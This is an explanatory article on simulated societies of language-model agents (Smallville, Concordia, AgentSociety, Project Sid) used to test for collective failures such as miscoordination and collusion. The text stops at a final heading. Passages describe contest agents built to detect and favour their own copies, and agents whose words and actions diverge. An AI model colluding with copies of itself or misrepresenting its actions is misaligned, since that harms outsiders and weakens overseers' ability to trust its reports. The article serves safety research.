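# Simulated societies of language-model agents as tests for collective failure

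## What are language-agent sandboxes, and what counts as a collective failure?

A language-agent sandbox is a closed or limited software environment in which several AI agents act on their surroundings and on each other while the software logs everything they do. The surroundings might be a town, a market or a village that shares a lake. Some researchers build sandboxes to imitate human society, and others to look for harm that appears only when many agents interact, which testing one agent at a time would miss.

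The agents run on language models, which developers train on enormous amounts of text until they can continue whatever text they receive. Chat assistants are the most familiar example. On its own, a model only produces text. It keeps no record of the last request, and it can't move money or send a message. To make an agent, an engineer writes a program that repeatedly sends the model its instructions and a description of the situation, reads the reply, carries out the action named in it, and sends back what happened. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness". The harness, also called the scaffold, is everything around the model that makes it an agent: the prompts (the written instructions), the memory, the tools, the order in which agents take turns, and the code that joins these parts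 together. A run is one complete execution of a sandbox, from its starting state to its end.

The same model can behave quite differently in a different scaffold, so a sandbox never tests a model by itself.

### The town of 25 agents

*Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) is the classic example, though the model it used is now outdated. It filled Smallville, a cartoon town drawn in the style of the video game The Sims, with 25 agents running on gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model. Each agent began as a paragraph of English. John Lin, for instance, keeps a pharmacy, likes helping people, and lives with his wife Mei and his son Eddy. The software split his paragraph at the semicolons and stored the pieces as his first memories.

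From there the agents went round a loop. At every time step the server sent each agent a description of whatever lay within its visual range, and the scaffold added these observations to a "memory stream", a dated list in plain English. The list soon grew too long for the model to read in one go, so the scaffold had to choose. It gave each memory a score:

score = recency + importance + relevance

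The system scored each memory on recency, importance and relevance, and rescaled each score to run from 0 to 1. Recency was multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the agent last retrieved the memory, so after a full day it was still at about 89% of its starting value before rescaling. The language model rated importance from 1 to 10 when the memory was stored (cleaning a room got 2, asking a crush out on a date got 8). Relevance measured how close the memory was in meaning to the present situation, by comparing numerical representations of the two texts. The highest-scoring memories went into the prompt.

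Two further steps, reflection and planning, kept the agents coherent over a day. When the importance marks of recent events added up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the scaffold showed the model its last 100 records, asked it what questions those records could answer, and stored the resulting conclusions as new memories. Park and colleagues call this reflection. To plan, an agent sketched its day in five to eight parts, then broke these into hours, and then into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, an agent that only asked itself what to do next would eat lunch at noon, at 12:30 and again at one.

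Finally, the Smallville agent acted by writing a sentence about what it was doing. Ordinary code moved its figure across the map. To update objects, the scaffold prompted the language model for what should change, and the model generated a new state, such as the coffee machine now brewing. Code and a model therefore each determined part of what happened in Smallville. In Concordia, a later software library from Google DeepMind, a dedicated component called the game master does this.

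In their famous example, Park and colleagues gave one agent, Isabella, the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party at her café, and gave another agent a crush. After two game days, 13 of the 25 agents knew about the party, including Isabella. Of the 12 who had heard about it, five came, three said they had other commitments, and four said they were interested but never put it in their plans. The number of agents who knew about a candidate for mayor rose from one to eight. The researchers traced each agent's knowledge back to a particular conversation in its memory, which is decent evidence that information passed from agent to agent.

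The evidence about the party comes from one run, with no comparison town that lacked the planted invitation or used a different model. The researchers did not study harm. They formally tested how believable the agents were by having 100 human judges rank interview answers from different versions of them.

### Harm that belongs to the group

Smallville becomes a safety experiment if the invitation is replaced with a false rumour about the pharmacy. A collective failure is harm to the group or to outsiders that arises from how agents interact and cannot be predicted from tests of each agent alone. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) sort such failures by the agents' objectives and by whether others want them to cooperate.

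Miscoordination is failure among agents that share a goal. To demonstrate this, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, where cars pull right for an ambulance, and another on Indian conventions, where cars pull left. The two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for copies without this training.

Conflict, in their broad sense, arises when agents with partly different goals reach an outcome that could be better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. Their everyday example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later.

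Collusion is cooperation that other people have good reason not to want. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017, and margins then rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. The software didn't need a secret meeting or an instruction to collude, since each program could learn that high prices were profitable. These programs were not language models, and the evidence is field data rather than an experiment, but the same kind of harm applies to language agents. Sellers gain at motorists' expense, so anyone who measured only how well the agents did would count this as a success.

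Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to shrink as models get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion may get worse with capability, because they stem from the agents' goals, which more capable agents pursue more effectively. They also allow for failures that come from plain incompetence or security holes, which fit none of these three kinds.

A group of agents can fail even when every agent passes its own test. Suppose a town has 20 restaurants with 15 tables each. An assistant books one table at every restaurant, lets its user pick one, and cancels the other 19. Tested alone, it works perfectly. But if fifteen such assistants book at the same time, they take all 300 tables, and a sixteenth user finds none, although 285 will come free once the first fifteen users choose. Every assistant behaved as it did in the test.

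A stricter tester might object that anyone who counted the bookings in the solo test could have used this arithmetic to predict the harm. That seems right, and it shows a weakness in the definition. Whether a failure "cannot be read off" solo tests depends on which tests people ran and what they scored, so a researcher who claims a collective failure should report both.

The driving experiment has a different weakness. The models received special training and the conventions clashed between the 5% and the 77.5% results, and the training alone might have made the models clumsier. Testing a pair of models that both learned the American rules would separate the two causes. Any difference that remained after that comparison would be the population effect, which is the difference in an outcome caused by the presence and behaviour of other agents, with all else held equal. An artifact is a result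 that people mistake for a population effect when it actually comes from the prompt, the scaffold or the analysis.

Artifacts of this kind can be convincing. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on herding in which agents browsed a news feed of 48 items and endorsed the ones they liked. The experimenters reshuffled the feed at each visit and varied whether agents could see earlier endorsements. The agents picked almost entirely from the first few positions. Visible endorsements had a slight effect. Having some helped an item near the top, but having more made no systematic difference, and no number of them could make up for a position near the bottom. If the feed had kept the same order for everyone, all the agents would have crowded onto the same few items. The log would have looked like clear evidence of imitation, even though most of the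 crowding would have come from each agent separately reading from the top.

### Two uses of the same software

How much such mistakes matter depends on what the sandbox is for. Van Duijn and colleagues note that interacting agents serve either to carry out tasks or to simulate human behaviour, and sandboxes have a similar pair of uses. The agents can stand in for people, as when a designer wants to know how users would treat a new forum or a social scientist wants to try out a theory. Sandboxes can also be used to study what a population of AI systems will do.

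The same behavior can be an error when a sandbox is used to simulate people and a finding when it is used to study the agents themselves. Smallville's agents, for example, were too agreeable. Isabella, a café owner, received suggestions for a Shakespeare reading and a professional networking event at her party, and she rarely said no, though neither suited her character. Park and colleagues list this among the faults and suspect instruction tuning, the stage of training that teaches a model to follow requests. It makes Isabella less convincing as a person, but it also shows how gpt-3.5-turbo agents treat each other's proposals. That finding is slightly worrying, since a population that rarely says no might pass on a bad idea as readily as a good one.

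Believability is an even worse measure of safety. Judges in the Smallville study rated the full software agents' answers above those of human crowdworkers, who had watched an agent's life and then written in its voice (29.89 against 22.95). The crowdworkers were not experts, and Park and colleagues meant them only as a basic standard. Even so, a scale on which software scores higher than people for believability is an unreliable guide to how people behave, and it gives no indication of whether a thousand purchasing agents would corner a market.

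Pierucci and colleagues require any account of group behaviour to show that the model can generate the pattern, identify the process behind it, and support that process with evidence from outside the simulation. The kind of outside evidence needed depends on what the simulation is for. A simulation standing in for human society has to match records of human beings, while one testing AI populations has to match AI agents as people deploy them, with the same models, tools, permissions and incentives. Resemblance to humans may even make the second kind of test less informative. A simulated bank run that unfolds just as real ones did might count as good evidence for a historian of banking, but a safety researcher has to ask whether the agents were responding to their situation or acting out a story about depositors. A persona such as "you are an anxious saver" makes the latter more likely.

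A finding can also be well established for agents without applying to people. A tightly controlled test of 50 identical trading agents might show beyond reasonable doubt that they fix prices, without showing whether human traders would, because human traders differ from one another.

### Why funders want such testbeds now

On 11 June 2026, Google DeepMind, the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, opened a research funding call worth up to $10 million, with support from Google.org. According to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), most safety evaluations test models in isolation, but agents from many organisations will soon negotiate and trade with one another. Sandboxes are the first of the call's four priority areas. The others are the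 science of agent networks, the infrastructure agents use to establish identity and reputation, and the oversight of agents already in use.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Guidance on Research Areas* puts sandboxes first because they address the "first major bottleneck", the lack of realistic environments that other people can reproduce, without which nobody can compare progress in the remaining areas. Its *Sandboxes and Testbeds* credits stylised games and simulated social settings, including Smallville, with important progress but also notes important limitations. It calls for frontier models that interact over long periods, with realistic tools, memory, communication channels and economic constraints. It also calls for agents that belong to different owners, whereas most of today's deployments are teams of agents under a single operator.

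The $10 million total will fund grants of up to $300,000 for exploratory work and up to $1 million for larger projects. By comparison, the single two-day run of Smallville cost thousands of dollars in model fees at 2023 prices. Applications closed in August and decisions were due in autumn 2026, but no awards had been publicly announced by early December.

The call is good evidence that funders want this research, but weaker evidence that populations of agents are dangerous. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists three papers that inspired the call, from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the foundation (the last by Hammond and colleagues), so the funders are supporting research into a problem they identified themselves. The sandboxes would still have to test whether populations of agents fail in ways that their members don't.

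### What else could explain a bad run

Suppose a run ends with every merchant in a simulated market charging the same inflated price. The prompt may have caused this, for example by telling each merchant to protect its profits by any means and describing its rivals as possible partners. The model may have matched the set-up to a published experiment and reproduced the ending from its training text, much as one Smallville agent described a neighbour named Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*. The result may also be chance, since a language model's replies vary from run to run, and the next ten runs might all end in a price war.

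## How does Concordia turn text into a world?

In Concordia, Google DeepMind's free software library, agents can attempt anything they can put into words. Unlike Smallville, a Concordia world has no map unless the researcher adds one. A game master decides what happens when an agent acts, like the human referee in Dungeons & Dragons. The game master usually relies on a language model too, which means much of the world is text that a model writes for the agents. This complicates safety tests because harm in the log may come from the agents or the game master.

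### One purchase, step by step

*Generative agent-based modeling with actions grounded in physical, social, or digital space* (Vezhnevets, Agapiou and colleagues, 2023) described Concordia's original design. To see how it works, suppose Mara, a fisher in a lakeside village, has 5 coins and wants a net that Tom sells for 8.

Mara's long-term memory is a store of sentences, which the scaffold searches much as in Smallville. Small pieces of software called components draw on this store, and each keeps one short statement about her up to date. One might hold "Mara has two children to feed", another "Mara plans to fish the deep end of the lake before winter", and another "Mara has 5 coins". A component can use the language model to summarise the relevant memories, or it can run ordinary code. For example, a hunger component might count calories. The current statements together make up Mara's working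 memory.

The scaffold joins these statements into one text and prompts the model for Mara's next action. The model outputs "Mara buys the net from Tom for 8 coins," which Concordia treats only as an attempted purchase.

The game master then decides what actually happened. It has its own memory and components, which describe the state of the world, such as who is at the market, what Tom has for sale, and how many coins each villager holds. The coins are a grounded variable, a quantity that code tracks so that agents can't change it just by saying so. The code compares Tom's price of 8 coins with Mara's 5, and the game master tells Mara that her action was invalid. It also writes an event statement, such as "Mara offers Tom her 5 coins, but he wants 8 and keeps the net." This statement is stored in the game master's memory as part of the village's official history.

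Finally, the game master sends observations. Mara and Tom each receive a sentence about the failed sale, while a fisher on the lake receives nothing. On her next turn, Mara might haggle, borrow three coins, promise Tom a share of her catch, or come back at night and steal the net. The main appeal of the design is that nobody had to program those options.

Vezhnevets and colleagues also write the cycle as four sampling steps. Leaving out the formatting of the prompts, and writing p( · | x) for the text a model may produce after reading x, they are:

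- component: zᵢ ~ p( · | z, m)
- action: a ~ p( · | z)
- event: e ~ p( · | w, a)
- observation: o ~ p( · | w′)

Here m is Mara's long-term memory, z is her working memory and zᵢ is one statement in it. The game master's working memory is w before the event and w′ after it. The sign ~ means that the model draws its text at random from the possible continuations. Because of the random draw in the third line, the same action in the same world can end differently on a second try, which matters for anyone counting harms.

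The grounding is also looser than the example suggests. The researcher chooses which variables to ground in each experiment. Vezhnevets and colleagues say only that the game master would "perhaps" stop agents from overspending, and someone has to write the code that does this. The game master also has to turn a sentence into a number before code can test it. "Mara pays Tom what he asked" contains no figure, and if a model wrongly interprets it as 5 coins, the code will accept the wrong amount.

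Many of Concordia's agents decide what to do by answering three questions: what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and what such a person would do. They don't normally calculate which action would benefit them most. If Mara overfishes the lake, we can conclude from the log that overfishing was a plausible next sentence in a story about Mara, but not that she worked out the gains and losses.

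### A game master made of parts

Google DeepMind released Concordia 2.0 in July 2025. The library's change log, *Releases* (Google DeepMind, 2026), lists its main change as "Game masters are now entities." *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) explains the idea, which comes from video-game software. An entity is a named container whose components determine everything it does. Mara, Tom and the game master are all entities, and a village council or a court could be one too.

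Every entity can observe and act. When the software asks it to act, any number of context components contribute text, and exactly one acting component turns that text into a single action. A separate program, the engine, sets the order of play. Agents can take turns, move at the same moment, or act whenever they like, as people do on social media. This order can affect the outcome. If two fishers want the last net, whoever goes first gets it when they take turns, but the game master has to settle the conflict when they move at the same moment.

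An experimenter can change one component and keep the rest the same. For example, they can give Mara a different planning component, or give the village the marketplace component added to Concordia in August 2025, which handles buying and selling in code. Without such a component, a model's output may determine whether a sale went through.

Concordia's components can have bugs of their own. Version 2.3, from February 2026, fixed one in which the memory treated identical actions in different rounds as duplicates, so the game master could resolve an event using stale data. Such a bug matters in a village where everyone takes the same catch every month, because a researcher needs to count those identical actions. A result therefore applies to a particular version of the game master as well as to a particular model. United Nations University's *The Concordia Simulation Builder Is Now Open Source*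 (2026), about a no-code interface to the library, links to the exact copy of version 2.4 used for the developers' published results, including two small changes to the game master.

### Evaluation, drama and simulation

The redesign paper divides Concordia's users by purpose, adapting an old theory about why people play tabletop games. Some want to evaluate AI systems, some want a good story, and some want to model how the real world works.

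A fair evaluation needs balanced starting conditions, clear measures of success and reproducible results. In Mara's village, for example, the net has to cost 8 coins for every agent under test. To test whether agents can generalise, the tester also has to vary the setting and the agents' partners in a controlled way.

Drama needs vivid characters and a plot, and it can make exceptions to the rules to get them. Tom might sell Mara the net on credit, then demand payment in the worst week of winter. Vezhnevets and colleagues suggest giving a villain knowledge of future events.

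In a simulation, causes must work as they do in reality, agents' behaviour must be based on evidence where there is any, and large-scale patterns must emerge without anyone writing them in by hand. For example, Tom should offer credit only if real traders like him do, and on similar terms.

They argue that no single scenario can serve all these purposes equally well, since the freedom that improves a story may undermine physical consistency. This seems right, and it makes a test for collective failure awkward to design, because the test needs both the repeatable conditions of an evaluation and the believable causes of a simulation. The test should keep drama out, since stories thrive on conflict and a narrating model that steers towards a good story may introduce the harm the researcher is looking for. Choosing "evaluation" as the purpose doesn't remove this risk, because the model learned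 from a great deal of fiction.

### The Concordia contest

The largest evaluation on the platform was a contest at the 2024 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, which drew 197 participants. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues published the results in December 2025 in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. The 25 teams that submitted a final agent supplied only the scaffold, meaning the code around the model. Every agent ran on Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, a small Google model from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

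The organisers built five settings in which an agent could do well only by finding gains that others would share:

- In Pub Coordination, friends with different tastes try to end up in the same pub, which may turn out to be closed.
- In Haggling, fruit merchants bargain over prices.
- In Labor Collective Action, workers choose between striking and earning a day's wage, and the boss gives way only if enough of them strike.
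- In State Formation, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.
- In Reality Show, contestants talk and then play short games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does.

Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the final evaluation used 14 held-out ones, with different times, places and numbers of players. In "resident" scenarios, most of the population were copies of the submitted agent, joined by a few unfamiliar agents. In "visitor" scenarios, the submitted agent was in the minority. The organisers wrote some of the unfamiliar agents to be naively generous, some to be stubborn, and some to cooperate only if others did. Some populations offered no real chance to cooperate, which tested whether the submitted agent could avoid being exploited.

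Scoring took several steps. A language model read the outcomes that the game master had produced and gave each agent a number. Smith and colleagues then rescaled that number using the lowest and highest scores theoretically possible in the scenario:

rescaled score = (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

They also ranked the agents by Elo, the rating system used in chess, where beating a rival raises a player's rating.

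The average rescaled score was 0.426. The theoretical maximum may be out of reach when a partner is stubborn, so a simple "rational agent" supplied by the organisers is a more informative baseline. Only five submissions did clearly better than this agent. Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, which suggests that they had tuned the agents to those scenarios. Others saw their agents say one thing and then do another.

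Smith and colleagues also labelled each setting in advance with the skills it should require. Scores were ten to twenty percentage points lower in settings that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. Every setting except Haggling has the persuasion label, so it is hard to tell whether agents struggle to persuade or Haggling is just easier.

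The top five submissions and the baseline then played each other in a final. The agent taehun_cgcal, which looked for common ground while still pursuing its own profit, rose from fourth place to first. The previous leader, in2ai_megamind, fell to last on Elo, below the baseline, though three other ranking methods placed it fourth. Only 26 Elo points had separated first from fifth before the final, which under the usual chess formula means the leader would beat the fifth-placed agent about 54% of the time. With a gap that small, some reshuffling would be likely even if partners made no difference, so the new order does not prove that an agent's success depends on its partners.

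Two teams noticed that resident scenarios filled the world with copies of their own agent. One designed its agent to detect clones and cooperate with them. The other wrote an agent called Sherlock, which looked for other Sherlocks and changed strategy when it found them. The teams came 20th and 23rd out of 26, so the tactic didn't lead to a high ranking, at least with Gemma 2. A more capable model might use it more effectively, and favouring their own copies is one plausible way for agents to begin colluding.

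As a test for collective failure, the contest has two gaps. It scored agents on their own returns in settings designed to reward cooperation, so the scores could reveal missed chances to cooperate but not harm to people outside the game. If the strikers had won their raise but ruined every shop in town, their scores might not have changed. Every agent also ran on the same model, so an "unfamiliar partner" was the same model with an unfamiliar scaffold, while agents from different companies may differ far more.

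### When the narrator causes the harm

If Mara, still without a net, threatens to burn down Tom's stall, the game master's model determines what happens next, because no grounded variable records the stall's condition. Its output might soften the harm, with Tom laughing and the two making up, or dramatise it, with the fire spreading to the whole market. It might also add an angry crowd that beats Mara, although no agent chose to join one. A researcher counting victims would get three different results from the same threat.

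The two papers that set out Concordia's design don't measure how often this happens. Dizaji (2024), in *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*, gives a hint that the game master's instructions affect the results. Six agents traded materials, built houses and paid taxes, while a component tracked their goods, votes and taxes. When the game master's goal was equality, agents seemed to build most under a government that decided centrally how to invest the taxes, but when its goal was productivity, they seemed to build most where each agent chose how to invest its own. Dizaji calls the work exploratory, and the game master also set the taxes, so the experiment can't show whether the difference came from biased narration or a change in policy.

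Grounded variables help most when harm can be measured as a number. If code tracks the fish in a lake, the narrator can't restock it just by writing that there are more. This only works if the code acts during the run. In the no-code interface, United Nations University uses "grounded variables" for a feature that can also have a language model extract a variable's history from the logs after the run has ended, which is too late to stop anyone from overspending.

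The game master has information about every agent and can also pass it between them. For example, an observation it writes for one merchant might mention the price that another was privately planning to charge. If both then charge that price, the log will look like collusion, although neither merchant contacted the other. Version 2.4 lets researchers turn off model-written observations to prevent "information leakage", according to the change log.

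Fixed scenes are the other main restraint on the game master. A scene sets the place, the people present and the events that must occur, which leaves less room to improvise. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) used fixed scenes to restage classic psychology experiments, again with Gemma 2. In one, the experimenter told participants they would have to eat a dead worm, made them wait, and then unexpectedly let them measure it instead. In the original study, 80% ate it anyway. Across 50 simulations per condition, agents whose components followed one theory of self-perception ate it 86% of the time, and agents without such components never did. Both kinds of agent faced the same scenes, so the scenes alone can't explain the difference.

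But Matyas and colleagues had to make many manual adjustments to the scenes and agents until the known effects appeared. The agents kept departing from the scenario, for example by treating a boring task as meditation or objecting to the worm on grounds of animal ethics. Another experiment tested whether people who lie for a small payment come to believe the lie. Its scene gave each paid agent a memory of having already agreed to tell the next participant that the dull task was enjoyable. That was reasonable for studying what happens after the lie, but it would invalidate a study of deception, because the agents' agreement to lie was written into the scene.

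A researcher can at least check how much the outcome depends on the game master. Concordia can save a run after each turn and reload it, use one model for the agents and another for the game master, and make an agent follow a strict script. A researcher could therefore have Mara make the same threat in the same market under ten different game masters. If the stall burns under only two of them, the fire depends more on the game master than on Mara.

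The safest rule is probably to let code determine whatever counts as harm and let the model narrate the rest. But researchers then have to decide in advance which harms to track, and the best reason to use an open-ended world is to find harms that nobody thought of. Researchers could first explore with the model narrating freely, then rerun any scenario that produced an alarming result with the relevant quantities tracked in code, to see whether the result recurs. They could also start with a world that already runs on code, as Project Sid did by putting its agents in the video game Minecraft.

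## How do AgentSociety and Project Sid compare with Concordia?

AgentSociety and Project Sid rely less than Concordia on a language model to decide what happens in the simulated world. AgentSociety, a simulator from Tsinghua University in Beijing, places its agents in a city where ordinary code handles roads, wages and taxes. Project Sid, by the company Altera, used Minecraft, whose rules determine whether an agent has a pickaxe. Both can still produce false signs of collective failure, because AgentSociety's agents have built-in human motives and Project Sid's agents were often bad at Minecraft.

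### Agents with built-in needs

Piao, Yan and colleagues (2025) built theories of human psychology into the scaffold of *AgentSociety* because they wanted its agents to behave like people. For example, an office worker called Wei would have a fixed profile (age, education and personality), a changing status (money and current needs) and a memory of events.

Wei's needs follow Maslow's hierarchy, a 1943 theory that ranks human needs from food and rest up to friendship and self-fulfilment. If he is hungry, the scaffold puts food ahead of friends and prompts the model for a plan, such as walking to a restaurant and ordering lunch. In Piao and colleagues' sample day, an agent's main need is safety during the morning's work, then food at 12:30, company at 13:30 and rest at 22:00.

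As events happen, the model picks a word for Wei's emotional state, writes a one-sentence thought, and rates his sadness, joy, fear, disgust, anger and surprise from 0 to 10. It also rates his support for topics, such as a political policy, on the same scale. The scaffold stores events in one stream and Wei's reactions in another, and links the two so a researcher can look up what happened just before his mood changed.

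The model doesn't choose exactly where Wei goes. It picks a type of place, such as a café, and the scaffold sets how far he will travel, given things like his age and the weather. A formula called the gravity model then gives the probability that someone at i goes to place j:

P(i → j) = (Sⱼ / Dᵢⱼ^β) / Σₖ (Sₖ / Dᵢₖ^β)

S is how attractive a place is, D is its distance, and β sets how strongly distance puts people off. Suppose two equally attractive cafés are 1 km and 2 km away, and β is 2. The near café gets a weight of 1 and the far one a weight of ¼, so Wei goes to the near one 80% of the time. If a thousand agents in his district crowd into the same café, the formula explains most of the crowding without assuming that any agent copied another.

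The city uses real road maps, and agents can walk, drive or take buses and taxis. Firms pay wages and adjust prices to supply and demand, the government taxes income, and banks pay interest on savings. A program called the supervisor can filter messages on the simulated social network and block accounts. Piao and colleagues acknowledge that the simulated economy leaves out unemployment, wage bargaining and detailed competition between firms. Since code also runs the firms, the published version couldn't show merchants agreeing to fix prices.

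### Ten thousand agents, nine messages each

AgentSociety runs each agent independently, with no set order of turns, and agents exchange messages through MQTT, a messaging system designed for networks of internet-connected devices. Ten thousand agents with their own connections would use up the computer's network ports, so the software puts them in groups that share connections. With 10,000 agents, using 32 groups instead of 8 cut the average time per round from 5,681 seconds to 459. Most of the remaining wait was for the language model, since the simulated city responded in about 30 milliseconds.

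Piao and colleagues report 5 million interactions in a simulation of more than 10,000 agents, but few of these were messages between agents. In their breakdown of an average agent's day, 466 of 492 interactions were requests for information from the city's map software, and only nine were messages to other agents. Ten thousand such agents would send about 90,000 messages a day, or 2% of all interactions. That is still far more conversation than Smallville had, but the message count is more relevant than the total for studying how agents influence each other.

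### Experiments on simulated people

Piao and colleagues used AgentSociety to reproduce human behavior, but their experiments also show what a researcher can vary and how much each result depends on agents affecting one another.

In the first experiment, agents discussed gun control. When they talked freely, 39% moved to more extreme opinions and 33% became more moderate. When agents received only persuasive messages they already agreed with, 52% became more extreme. When they received only opposing messages, 89% became more moderate and the other 11% switched sides. Piao and colleagues interpret the 52% result as an echo chamber. But a single agent reading the same messages might have shifted just as far, especially since language models tend to be agreeable, so this isn't yet evidence of a population effect.

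The second experiment depended more on interaction, with several hundred agents passing on messages about a real scandal involving a chained woman in the Chinese city of Xuzhou. Inflammatory messages reached more agents than neutral ones and provoked stronger emotions. The researchers then used a language model to detect inflammatory content and tried two kinds of moderation. Suspending accounts that repeatedly shared such content worked better than cutting the connection between a sender and a receiver. Of all the experiments, this one comes closest to a test for collective failure, because the harm spread from agent to agent and the researchers compared ways to limit it.

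AgentSociety also simulated a basic income of $1,000 a month, based on a Texas trial. It ran the economy once with the payments, which started at step 96, and once without. Over the next 24 steps, the payments raised spending and lowered scores on a standard depression questionnaire, as in Texas. Because each version ran only once, some of the difference could be due to chance.

AgentSociety simulated Hurricane Dorian, which hit the southeastern United States in 2019, by giving weather updates to 1,000 agents in Columbia, South Carolina. The share of agents travelling fell from between 70% and 90% to about 30%, then recovered. Daily trips followed roughly the same curve as real movement data. This is decent evidence that the agents respond sensibly to storms, but agents who never met could produce the same curve by each deciding to stay at home.

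The April 2026 version of the paper adds a contest in a simulated Beijing. Six research teams had one simulated day to persuade 200 agents to travel in greener ways, using conversations, posters and city-wide announcements. On the second day the researchers surveyed the agents and recorded how they travelled. All six teams raised the agents' environmental scores and cut their travel emissions. The best team relied mostly on appeals to personal moral duty, but six teams are too few to establish that such appeals work best. The researchers measured what agents did as well as what they said, which is useful for safety tests.

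A later version, AgentSociety 2, turns needs, cognition and planning into separate skills. A language model selects which skills to run from short descriptions of them. Researchers can write new skills, swap parts of the environment and replay a recorded experiment. Its examples include the Prisoner's Dilemma and a tragedy of the commons, in which users ruin a resource they share. This version is better for studying AI agents because researchers can compare the same agents with and without the needs skill.

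It also creates new things to check. Two agents with identical settings may run different skills. The component that connects agents to the environment's code also relies on a language model, so a misread request could bring back a little of Concordia's referee problem.

### PIANO and the imaginary pickaxe

Project Sid started from a different problem, which is that an agent with separate modules for speech and action can say one thing and do another. *Project Sid* (Ahn, Becker and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which Bob asks Abby for a pickaxe. Her speech module outputs "Sure thing!" while her action module sends her off to explore. Bob then tries to mine with a pickaxe he doesn't have. Abby didn't lie or break a promise on purpose, but the log would look the same as if she had.

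Producing speech and action in a single model call would prevent this, but Ahn and colleagues argue that it stops being practical once an agent also has to control its gaze, facial expression and limbs. They also wanted agents to respond to people in real time and react to sudden danger without waiting for planning to finish. PIANO (Parallel Information Aggregation via Neural Orchestration) therefore runs ten modules at once, at different speeds. Small, fast neural networks handle reflexes, while slower modules set goals. All the modules read and update a shared record of the agent's state.

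One module, the cognitive controller, keeps the others consistent. It receives a filtered selection of this record and makes a single high-level decision, which the software sends to the other modules. If the decision is for Abby to give Bob the pickaxe, her words and actions should both follow from it. The filter also gives the designer a lot of influence over how agents behave. Ahn and colleagues note that always letting social information through would produce highly sociable agents. A researcher who finds such agents forming cliques should therefore check the filter before attributing the cliques to group dynamics.

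Project Sid uses Minecraft because it is open-ended, lets agents both talk and act, and supports large numbers of them. Its roughly 1,000 kinds of item also provide a measure of progress that doesn't depend on anyone's description. To mine diamonds, for instance, an agent needs an iron pickaxe, which requires smelted iron, which requires coal and a stone pickaxe.

The researchers first tested 25 agents too far apart to meet. After half an hour, the agents had collected 17 different items on average, but some had fewer than five and the best had 30 to 40, mainly because some started in rich forests and others in caves. A researcher who saw a similar gap within a village might mistake it for exploitation, even though it can arise among agents that never meet.

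### Jobs, taxes and the Flying Spaghetti Monster

In the experiment on jobs, 30 agents lived together for 20 minutes, all with the same personality and the same goal of building an efficient village. Every 5 to 10 seconds, each could set itself a new goal after reading a summary of what the others were doing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, then labelled each agent's role from its last five goals. The agents settled into different jobs, such as farmer, miner and guard, and mostly kept them. Their actions matched their jobs, with farmers gathering seeds and guards crafting fences. When the researchers removed the social awareness module, the agents' roles became more alike and kept changing.

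The researchers ran each version three times. Removing the module is informative, but it isn't the same as removing the other agents, because the scaffold may also work less well with a part missing. A cleaner test would keep the module and feed it summaries from an unrelated village. The prompt also told agents to keep their current goal unless they had already accomplished it, so at least some of the stability came from the instructions.

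A smaller experiment is closer to a study of harm. A chef agent had a limited supply of food to share among four hungry characters, some friendly and some hostile. Over six repeats, it gave the most to those it thought liked it best. A village that distributed food this way would leave unpopular agents hungry, even if each gift looked kind.

The tax experiment had 25 ordinary agents, three planted influencers and an election manager. The law required agents to put 20% of their belongings into a community chest during a 20-second window every two minutes. After five minutes, agents gave feedback on the law. The election manager turned the feedback into amendments, the ordinary agents voted on them, and the new law took effect halfway through the 20-minute run.

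At first the agents paid about 20%, although the village had no police. In one run with anti-tax influencers, the agents voted to lower the rate to between 5% and 10%, and payments fell to 9%. Pro-tax influencers raised payments. The researchers ran each condition four times. In a control where the agents and influencers talked as before but the law couldn't change, payments stayed the same, so the influencers affected payments by changing the law and not through talk alone.

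For a safety researcher, this is a slightly alarming result. Three agents changed what everyone paid, and the rest complied without enforcement.

However, the prompts make this result less impressive. An anti-tax influencer called Thorin was instructed that the rate "should be around 5-10%", and it ended up in that range. Influencers also gave feedback on the law, and the election manager was a language model, so Thorin's number could have gone from his prompt to the ballot without him persuading anyone. The other agents would only have had to vote yes. Ahn and colleagues report that ordinary agents' feedback also turned against taxes, so persuasion probably played some part. Repeating the experiment without feedback from influencers would show how large that part was.

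Project Sid also tested a simpler scaffold without the social, goal and grounding modules. With this scaffold, tax payments rose after the vote whichever side the influencers took. The influencers' effect on payments therefore depended on the scaffold as well as on which influencers were in the village.

The largest experiment ran 500 agents for two and a half hours in six towns and the surrounding countryside. Twenty of the agents were priests of Pastafarianism, a parody religion that worships the Flying Spaghetti Monster, and were told to convert as many others as possible. The number of converts was still growing after two hours, and the religion spread to new towns as priests and converts travelled.

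The definition of a convert was very loose, though. An agent counted as a direct convert once it said "Pastafarian" or "Spaghetti Monster", and as an indirect one if it said "pasta" or "spaghetti". An agent that replied "No thanks, I'm not a Pastafarian" would have counted as a direct convert. Agents also remained converts permanently, so the count could never fall. The results show that the words spread in one run, but they are much weaker evidence that belief did.

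For the same run, the researchers used a language model to summarise the agents' goals and list the ideas that spread among them. The list of cultural memes includes dance parties, meditation circles and "Oak Log Crafting Syndrome", which is described there as an error pattern. Some agents had apparently become fixated on oak logs, and the model wrongly classified this as a cultural meme.

### The three platforms side by side

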